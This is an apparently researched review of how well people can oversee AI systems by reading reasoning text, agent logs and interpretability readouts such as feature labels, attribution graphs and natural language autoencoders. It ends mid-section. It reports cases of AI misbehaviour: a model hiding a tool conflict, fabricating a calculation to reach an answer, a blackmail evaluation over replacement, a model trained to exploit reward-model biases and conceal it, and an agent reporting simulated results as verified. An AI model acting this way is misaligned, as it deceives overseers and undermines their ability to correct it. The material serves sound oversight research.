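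One question concerned a simple problem: James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, so how many meters does he run? Partway through its reasoning, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences the model needed in order to write this:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters
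- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

They also saw that the new sentence after the deletion began "So first, maybe I should find ...". The answer is C, because the model took a different next step without it. Someone looking for the source of the number would choose B, but without B the model could still read the 60 meters in the problem.

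Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, based on school-level math problems and reasoning by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They got 29% right on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People spent about 52 seconds on a question, but those who took longer were no more accurate. Neither a technical background nor experience with AI made a measurable difference.

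Pooling the participants' answers helped somewhat. The most popular choice was right on 20 of the 50 questions (40%), compared with about 12 or 13 expected from guessing. It was also right 40% of the time on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, so agreement among readers did not indicate that they had understood the model.

People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen3's. The models could really differ, but everyone answered the same 50 questions, so a few unusual questions could have produced much of the gap.

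### Is deleting a sentence a fair test?

An overseer often doesn't need to meet the standard this test sets. To check James's total, they can multiply three numbers without knowing what led the model to its next sentence. Deleting C changed that sentence, but this doesn't show that the deletion would have changed the answer.

Deleting a sentence can also fail to show that the model used its information, if that information appears twice. In a question about sheep in three cities, the model worked out that Charleston had 4 times 20 sheep. Most participants said this depended on an earlier sentence giving Charleston four times as many sheep as Seattle. Levy and colleagues counted that as wrong, but the model had repeated the fact just before the calculation, so deleting the first mention left the second in place. The participants were right that the model needed the information, even though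 it didn't need that particular sentence. Always picking the most likely word causes another problem, because when two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can change which one the model picks.

Yet some of the dependencies would matter to an overseer, such as those that affect whether a model checks its work. In a problem about discounted glasses, the model calculated a total and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the opening words "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier, the model stated the total without first writing that question. Few readers would trace the question to those opening words.

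Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer instead. They cut the reasoning off just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included:

effect of a step = share reaching the answer with the step − share without it

In one geometry problem, the model twice suggested that it might have made a mistake, in two sentences that look almost equally important on the page. The first had no effect. The second uncovered a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

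This method leaves no artificial gap in the text and does not depend on a single regeneration. However, it measures an effect near zero for a necessary calculation that the model would have made anyway, because the 50 continuations generated without it usually include the same calculation. The method therefore finds steps that change the course of the reasoning, but it can miss other steps that the answer depends on.

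Du and colleagues then asked language models to identify the influential steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the data allowed. Special training helped a good deal when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one. The study used reasoning from small models and had no human participants, so it doesn't give a human error rate. The results suggest that some of the information needed to identify influential steps isn't in the text in any form these language models could use.

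The deletion test behind the 29% measures the mismatch between what a reader thinks the model depended on and what it actually depended on. The test alone can't show whether the mismatch comes from the text or the reader, but the results with AI readers make it unlikely that people were simply careless.

### Can readers tell a right answer from a wrong one?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment.

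Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards in favor of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. In the table, the fault to catch is a wrong answer, and the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
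|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning text | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer-only group, people who saw these arguments rejected 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers and accepted 7 points more of the right ones.

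The sensitivity figures don't support the word "only". People who read the full reasoning were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′) as people who read two-sided arguments, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The groups differed mainly in their criterion, or how readily they accepted an answer. The two-sided arguments led people to reject about 7 more of every 100 wrong answers and about 7 more of every 100 right ones, which is preferable if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake.

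All of these differences are uncertain, because each percentage rests on about 100 judgments and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. The one-sided argument has the clearest drawback. People who saw it rejected the fewest wrong answers of any group, yet they rated it the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

People's feeling that they had understood the reasoning text was a poor guide to whether they had judged the answer correctly. When they found the text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. This experiment measured how well people judge an answer from the text, and its results would have been the same if the text were unrelated to the model's computation.

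### Finding a planted error

To isolate misreading, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into some correct solutions by the model GPT-5. The solutions averaged about four steps. Fifty people then looked for errors in solutions to one problem, presented in six formats.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarm rate | Preferred overall |
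|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, chosen by majority vote among five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then the solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People found nearly all the errors in plain reasoning and raised few false alarms, but more of them preferred the version with a plan. They most often said errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller questions, the format with the highest false alarm rate.

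The ranking of the formats is uncertain. Each person judged only one solution per format, so 95.5% is probably 21 of 22 errors, and the gap between false alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% may be only three judgments. The second and third formats both show a single chain of steps, yet their scores differ by 22 points, which suggests that the particular errors or chance strongly affected the results.

Still, 95.5% is far above the 30% or so that peer reviewers managed with planted errors. People can read reasoning text well when, as here, the solutions are very short, they know they are looking for errors, and they can check most steps against the problem. Even then, identifying which step led most directly to the answer was evidently harder than spotting a false one, because participants agreed little about it. Lim and colleagues measured agreement between 0.11 and 0.37 across the formats, on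 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

### Reading an agent's log

Action logs have an advantage over reasoning text because most of the events they describe took place outside the model, where someone can check them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people check the logs of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

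In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

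Those were mostly misreadings or oversights. In a pizza-ordering task, however, the log itself was wrong. It listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log. Checking the cart would have revealed the error, but rereading the log would not.

The second study compared three shorter, handmade displays. People identified 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes a task. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks, but it fits the reason participants often gave for accepting wrong results, which was that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, so people can miss a badly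 executed step if the plan is sensible.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the original display with one that linked the checklist to the full log. Half of the results were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when people caught a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
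| Confidence when people missed one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, and that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The new display may have saved time, but people who missed an error with it were more confident that nothing was wrong. One possible reason is that when the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist repeated the claim with a green check mark.

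### Is the evidence in the log?

A log can help only if it contains signs of the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent runs, found that in 68 runs (72%) the log contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the mistake had visible effects. The agents changed course because of that evidence in only seven of them. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

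This result shows what was available to read, but not whether people would find it. The researchers also knew that each run contained an error, which makes a contradiction much easier to recognize. In more than a quarter of the runs, even a perfect reader would have found no such warning in time.

Many people read only the agent's closing summary, which may leave out the contradiction. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats what these summaries contain as a question to settle before asking how people read them. It also describes interviews with developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that some oversight happens before any log exists, when developers restrict what the agent may do or plan the work with it.

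### From checking to catching

People can also check the work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The code passed the supplied automatic checks, but participants were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. A participant could find the defect by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

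Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The researchers traced where the other attempts went wrong:

| Stage | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

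Nearly everyone checked something, but only about half produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Of those who did, 86% recognized the defect and the other five people misread the evidence. Far more people therefore missed the defect because they checked the wrong thing than because they misread what they found. The aircraft inspectors also missed far more defects by failing to find them than by misjudging the ones they found.

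Participants were usually confident in the code even when they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator than their confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code.

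After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, while the share of participants who did extra checking stayed at about 92%. They seem to have checked more effectively rather than more often, perhaps partly because of practice.

An obvious failure also appeared to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

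## What can people learn from readouts of a model's internals?

Readouts of a model's activations don't depend on the model's own account of its work, so they could expose gaps in its reasoning text and action logs. But researchers have tested the tools that produce these readouts much more thoroughly than they have tested people's ability to interpret them.

### How a feature gets its label

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a dictionary that turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features, of which fewer than 1% are typically active at once.

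Nobody can label that many features by hand, so a language model does it. The model receives snippets of text that activated a feature, often the ones that activated it most strongly, and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. The reader sees the label and a list of snippets with the active words highlighted.

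A label can fit all of those snippets and still be wrong. If every snippet contains the word "coffee", then "coffee" and "words that begin with coff" describe them equally well. Rereading the snippets won't show which label is right, but testing a text that contains the word "coffin" would.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found that a feature labeled "references to coffee" in the open model Llama 3.1 responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". They then suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket", so the feature affected the spelling and not the subject.

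A feature labeled as about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labeled as about exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded to a camera's exposure setting. Another, labeled as about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. An overseer who saw that label next to an ordinary transcript might think the model was representing climate change.

Two features with the same label can do different things. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose labels mentioned coffee. Three shared the label "references to coffee", but they responded to different words and changed the model's output in different ways.

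These are selected cases, so they don't give an error rate. Ronge and colleagues also found features that behaved as labeled, including another coffee feature that responded to the topic in English, German and Japanese. But a reader can't tell the accurate labels from the inaccurate ones just by looking at them.

### When a feature fails to respond

A feature may also stay inactive on text that matches its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 snippets that activated each feature, had a language model write 10 similar texts, and measured the share of the new texts that activated the feature. They call this share the feature's sensitivity, meaning its hit rate rather than the d′ of signal detection theory.

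Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were at fault, people compared some of them with the original snippets without knowing the source of each. They judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating snippets.

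Most features with good scores therefore responded fairly reliably. But the snippets show only where a feature was active, so a reader can't use them to identify the unreliable ones. If a feature labeled "harmful requests" is inactive on a transcript, the request may be harmless, or the feature may have failed to respond to a harmful one.

The 6% may not apply to features in general, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own snippets. They kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity, so dividing the model into finer features doesn't solve the problem of low sensitivity.

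One cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. A "math" feature may stay inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked sensible alone, and the expert noticed the gap only by comparing them.

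### Experts at work on feature labels

That expert was one of three interpretability researchers who each spent about two hours diagnosing features. On average, they took 45 to 56 seconds to judge whether a feature's descriptions fit its snippets, and 50 to 65 seconds to work out what was wrong with a poor one. At that pace, one person would need more than 200 hours to judge the whole dictionary once, so a classifier extended their verdicts to the remaining features. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the features counted as well explained.

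One of the paper's authors later prepared reference verdicts for 233 features with a language model's help, taking about two minutes per feature. Against these, the experts' verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrong classifications. The reference verdicts are only another informed opinion, because nobody knows a feature's true meaning.

The experts still caught many features that respond to texts with no common pattern, which automatic scores mostly missed. The experts' sessions, including the classifier's verdicts, identified 67% to 87% of these features in the reference set. Automatic scores alone identified 10% and rated 58% as well-explained.

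Reading order may matter too. The expert who read the generated descriptions before the snippets later reversed three verdicts, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring on the descriptions. They did not see this in the two experts who read the snippets first. With three participants, this is only a hint, and they deliberately chose a case study over a controlled experiment. No controlled study yet shows how often readers accept a wrong label, or whether labels help them catch a model's faults.

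*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates selected activating examples alone as weak evidence for a feature's label. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts the feature's activity on new text, and stronger still if it survives counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. One of Kim's experts wanted to type in text and see whether a feature responded. Typing "coffin" would have been enough to test the coffee feature's label.

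### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard example of an attribution graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized this answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

To build the graph, researchers replace part of the model with a substitute made of features, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. They run the prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones:

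influence of A on B = activity of A × weight of the connection from A to B

The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program prunes the features and connections that contribute least to the output. The default settings typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes but reduce the explained behavior by only 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Looking at 10,000 connections for one second each would take nearly three hours.

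Researchers then group features that have related meanings and play similar roles. In the Dallas graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, while a "capital" group activates one that promotes naming a capital. Together these lead to "Austin". The model uses a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so both guesses about how it might work were partly right.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives figures for a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Heavy pruning left 40 to 80 nodes per graph, and lighter pruning left about 585. People had annotated 15 graphs, sorting an average of 34 features per graph into between six and seven groups. Those 34 features would be about 6% of the nodes in a 585-node graph, so the grouped diagram can leave out most of what survived pruning. Even six groups are more than the four variables most adults can relate at once, although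 a reader can follow the arrows one by one.

The diagram is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the original model's activations. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". These tests are much stronger evidence for the Texas step than the diagram alone. They are not conclusive, however, because an edit can change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

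### How long a graph takes, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can identify key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though follow-up tests can take longer. Patel and colleagues also say that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours, but they cite that paper, so there is only one estimate, and it comes from the people who built the tool. A language model can now do the grouping for less than a dollar per graph, which saves labor but doesn't establish that the groups are right.

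Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long as the successes, each insight would require four to eight hours of reading. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These figures are from 2025 and concern one model, so newer tools may do better.

Readouts of a model's internals can show an overseer things that its reasoning text doesn't. In one case, they showed that the model had worked backward from a target answer, making up the result of an intermediate calculation to reach it. Someone reading only the reasoning text would have seen a calculation that seemed to lead to the answer.

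But a graph can also make something important look irrelevant. It shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. In one example, the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph showed almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention, which the method doesn't explain. A reader unaware of this gap could conclude that the word hardly mattered.

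The substitute model is another source of error. In a test on a small model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time. Researchers correct the difference for each prompt by adding error terms to the graph, but nobody can interpret those terms.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding nothing should change an overseer's mind only a little. A calculation with partly invented figures shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a harmful mechanism lies behind a behavior, and that a graph would reveal it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a reader finds nothing, the chance is still

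(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

No controlled study has measured how often readers of attribution graphs catch a fault. The one-in-four figure is how often experienced researchers felt they had learned something. The share of real faults they would notice could be higher or lower.

### How an NLA turns numbers into text

Reading a natural language autoencoder's output takes no such training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

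loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ error from guessing the average

A score of 0 means the text was no more useful than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

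Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so before the main training the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. Both copies learned from these guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of short paragraphs with topic headings persisted through later training, so when a readout sounds like a thoughtful analyst, at least its tone comes from Claude's guesses.

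Each readout describes the activation at one token and is about 500 tokens long, or about 375 words at three words for every four tokens. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person would take about a minute and a half to read one readout and about 80 minutes to read fifty, not counting the time to check them.

### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

The loss used to train a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't reward the verbalizer for describing activations accurately. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. They therefore think NLAs bring back the problem with reasoning text, where people treat words that accompany a process as a report on it.

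The confabulation results support this argument. An NLA produced a false claim that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such a claim could still help the reconstructor because it points to the right country and period. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, and that deleting false but related claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. However, these differences were too noisy to use for judging whether any single claim was true.

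The NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that confabulation and writing defects increased when they trained open models this way. Their alternative method limits this increase by modeling the whole range of activations that fit a description, while keeping the gains in useful information.

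An experiment also suggests that the text can capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its NLA text at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked cleanly only about half the time. Shuffling the NLA text, paraphrasing it, or translating it into French also did little damage to the reconstruction, so the text probably didn't carry a hidden code between the two copies.

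None of this establishes that a particular sentence in a readout is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness by whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. A readout that convinces an overseer may contain one accurate sentence and four inaccurate ones.

### Trusting themes over details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers of these readouts to look for themes and to give a specific claim more weight if it recurs at several tokens. In their tests, claims about the general subject of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in readouts of nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

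This advice is sensible, but the tests covered only claims about the input text, so we don't know whether the pattern holds for claims about the model's reasoning. Nearby activations also share most of their context, so ten readouts that agree are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

People can misread a readout even when its theme is accurate. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

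The NLA text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. Someone who saw only that readout could easily have concluded that the deception was planned.

### What fifty tokens can miss

Running an NLA on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so researchers usually choose which tokens to examine.

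To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript. A language model graded the NLA text for each token and flagged the transcript if any of it showed suspicion. Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. The grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

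In one evaluation, however, the NLA method flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read what the model had written. The evaluation tests whether the model will blackmail Kyle, an engineer in a simulated workplace, after it learns that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined and did not mention a test, but the NLA text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

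The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the written suspicion took up only a small part. Suppose it covers 40 tokens out of 4,000 (invented figures). The chance that at least one of 50 random tokens falls inside it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The sample would miss the passage about three times in five. More samples would help only up to a point, because the NLA text showed no sign of the written suspicion, even at tokens right next to it. Anyone who read the response could have found the sentence. An overseer should therefore read the model's words as well as the NLA text, because the readout may leave out things the words reveal.

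### When a readout leads to the cause

NLAs have been most convincing when they suggested something that researchers could check in another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

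In five transcripts, each with a different language, the NLA text referred to the eventual language well before the model used it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so their explanation no longer depended on trusting the NLA.

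Researchers can also test NLAs on models with known secrets. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a particular word. They applied an NLA to the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a similar test, in which the NLA must reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English. In both cases the researchers know the answer, but an overseer investigating an unfamiliar model does not.

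### The auditing game

The most realistic test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Researchers trained it on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes and, according to Anthropic, asked for tips.

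The auditors were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some could search the target model's training data. An auditor won by finding the root cause of the target's odd habits, which was that the target had learned that these habits exploited errors in reward models. Another Claude model graded the auditors' reports. The table shows what an NLA added.

| Training data available to the agent | Result of adding an NLA |
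|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
| All stages of training | Agents won more often |
| Only the first stage, which contained the fictional study | No benefit, because searching the data already worked well |

Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably raise the success rate in any of these settings. They revealed individual habits (one feature, for example, represented chocolate in recipes) but not the habits' common cause. NLAs helped agents connect a habit to that cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

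The choice of layer affected what the NLA could reveal. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced references to reward-model bias, and sometimes named the fictional study. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the reward model. Someone with only the readouts from the later layer would have had to infer the connection between those biases and the reward model.

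These agents could query the model and read many NLA texts, so their results don't show how well a person would do. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of human researchers investigate a model without telling them its hidden objective. The teams could use sparse autoencoder features and other methods, such as analyzing the training data, so the exercise doesn't isolate the benefit of reading features.

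No controlled study has tested whether NLA text helps people judge a model. Such a study would be fairly simple to run. One group of overseers would see only the transcripts, and another would see the same transcripts with NLA text. Some transcripts would contain known faults, and researchers would count each group's hits and false alarms. The transcripts without faults should include some whose NLA text wrongly suggests deception.

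## How much of a model's behavior could a team of readers cover?

We can estimate how many attribution graphs or how much NLA text a team of readers could get through in a year. The estimate assumes 20 full-time readers, and few of its inputs are measurements.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 20 | Assumed |
| Reading time | 6 hours a day, 220 days a year | Assumed |
| Time per attribution graph | 1.5 hours | Middle of the one to two hours that Lindsey and colleagues estimate |
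| Graphs that give insight | 25% | Lindsey and colleagues' experience with one model in 2025 |
| Reading speed | 240 words a minute | Measured (Brysbaert's 238, rounded) |
| Hit rate | 70% | Measured, but for aircraft inspectors checking metal clips |

The team then has

20 × 6 × 220 = 26,400 hours a year

which is enough for 17,600 graphs. If a quarter of them give insight, 4,400 are usable. Six hours of close reading a day is probably optimistic, since people's minds wander when faults are rare.

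A graph also covers very little behavior. Each graph that Patel and colleagues studied traces the choice of a single next word, such as "Austin". A response of 2,000 tokens contains 2,000 of these choices, so all the graphs a team of readers reviewed in a year would cover fewer than nine such responses in full. The readers would have to choose which words to graph.

### The cost of reading everything

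NLA text is hard to cover because there is so much of it. At 150 words per token, a 2,000-token response produces 300,000 words, which would take one person about 21 hours to read.

That length is too short. It is the low end of the 150 to 200 words that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allowed for the summaries they first trained the NLA on, and the finished NLA seems to write more. Its published description of the line break in the rabbit couplet has about 230 words. If every description were that long, the reading time for the response would be 32 hours, and at the full 500 tokens per description it would be about 52 hours. Even then, the reader would have learned only what the descriptions convey about one layer of the model.

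The next table compares several kinds of reading, counting 230 words per NLA description and three words for every four tokens. The times cover only reading, except for graphs and feature labels, where they also include interpretation.

| What the team reads | Time per item | Items per year |
|---|---|---|
| NLA text for every token of a 2,000-token response | 32 hours | 830 |
| Attribution graph | 1.5 hours | 17,600 |
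| NLA text for 50 tokens of a response | 48 minutes | 33,000 |
| The 2,000-token response itself | 6 minutes | 250,000 |
| Feature label with its example snippets | 50 seconds | 1.9 million |

The number of items therefore varies by a factor of more than 2,000, depending on the choice of material. Feature labels are the only kind of readout a team might cover completely. At the pace of the experts in Kim and colleagues' study, 20 people could go through that study's 16,384 features in about two working days. A dictionary of 30 million features would take the same team almost 16 years. Readers would also learn only the features' labels, not which features were active in a given conversation.

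### How much do models produce?

The team may be able to cover a small deployment. If a company's agents produce 1,000 transcripts a week and each takes half an hour to review, 20 people can just about review them all.

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At one graph per message, the team's year of work would cover 0.6 seconds of that traffic. If the readers skipped internal readouts and read only the responses, at 2,000 tokens each, they would cover about nine seconds.

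Current volumes are probably higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report from December 2026, cites Bloomberg as putting the number above 1.2 billion. If the average user still sent as many messages as in mid-2025, the total would be about 4.3 billion a day. That estimate may be too low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using the chatbot more often over time.

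Google's traffic from other companies' software that uses its models reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is about 24 billion words a minute. At 240 words a minute each, 100 million people would have to read around the clock to keep up.

### What a clean sample can rule out

A team can still learn something about outputs it never reads by checking a random sample, much as a pollster learns about voters without interviewing all of them. Suppose that a share p of a model's outputs is faulty and that readers recognize every fault they see. The chance that n random checks find nothing is

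(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, a clean sample is good evidence that the fault rate is lower than p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for rare faults the 95% limit is simply 3 ÷ n. Readers who catch only a share h of the faults in front of them find fewer, which loosens the limit:

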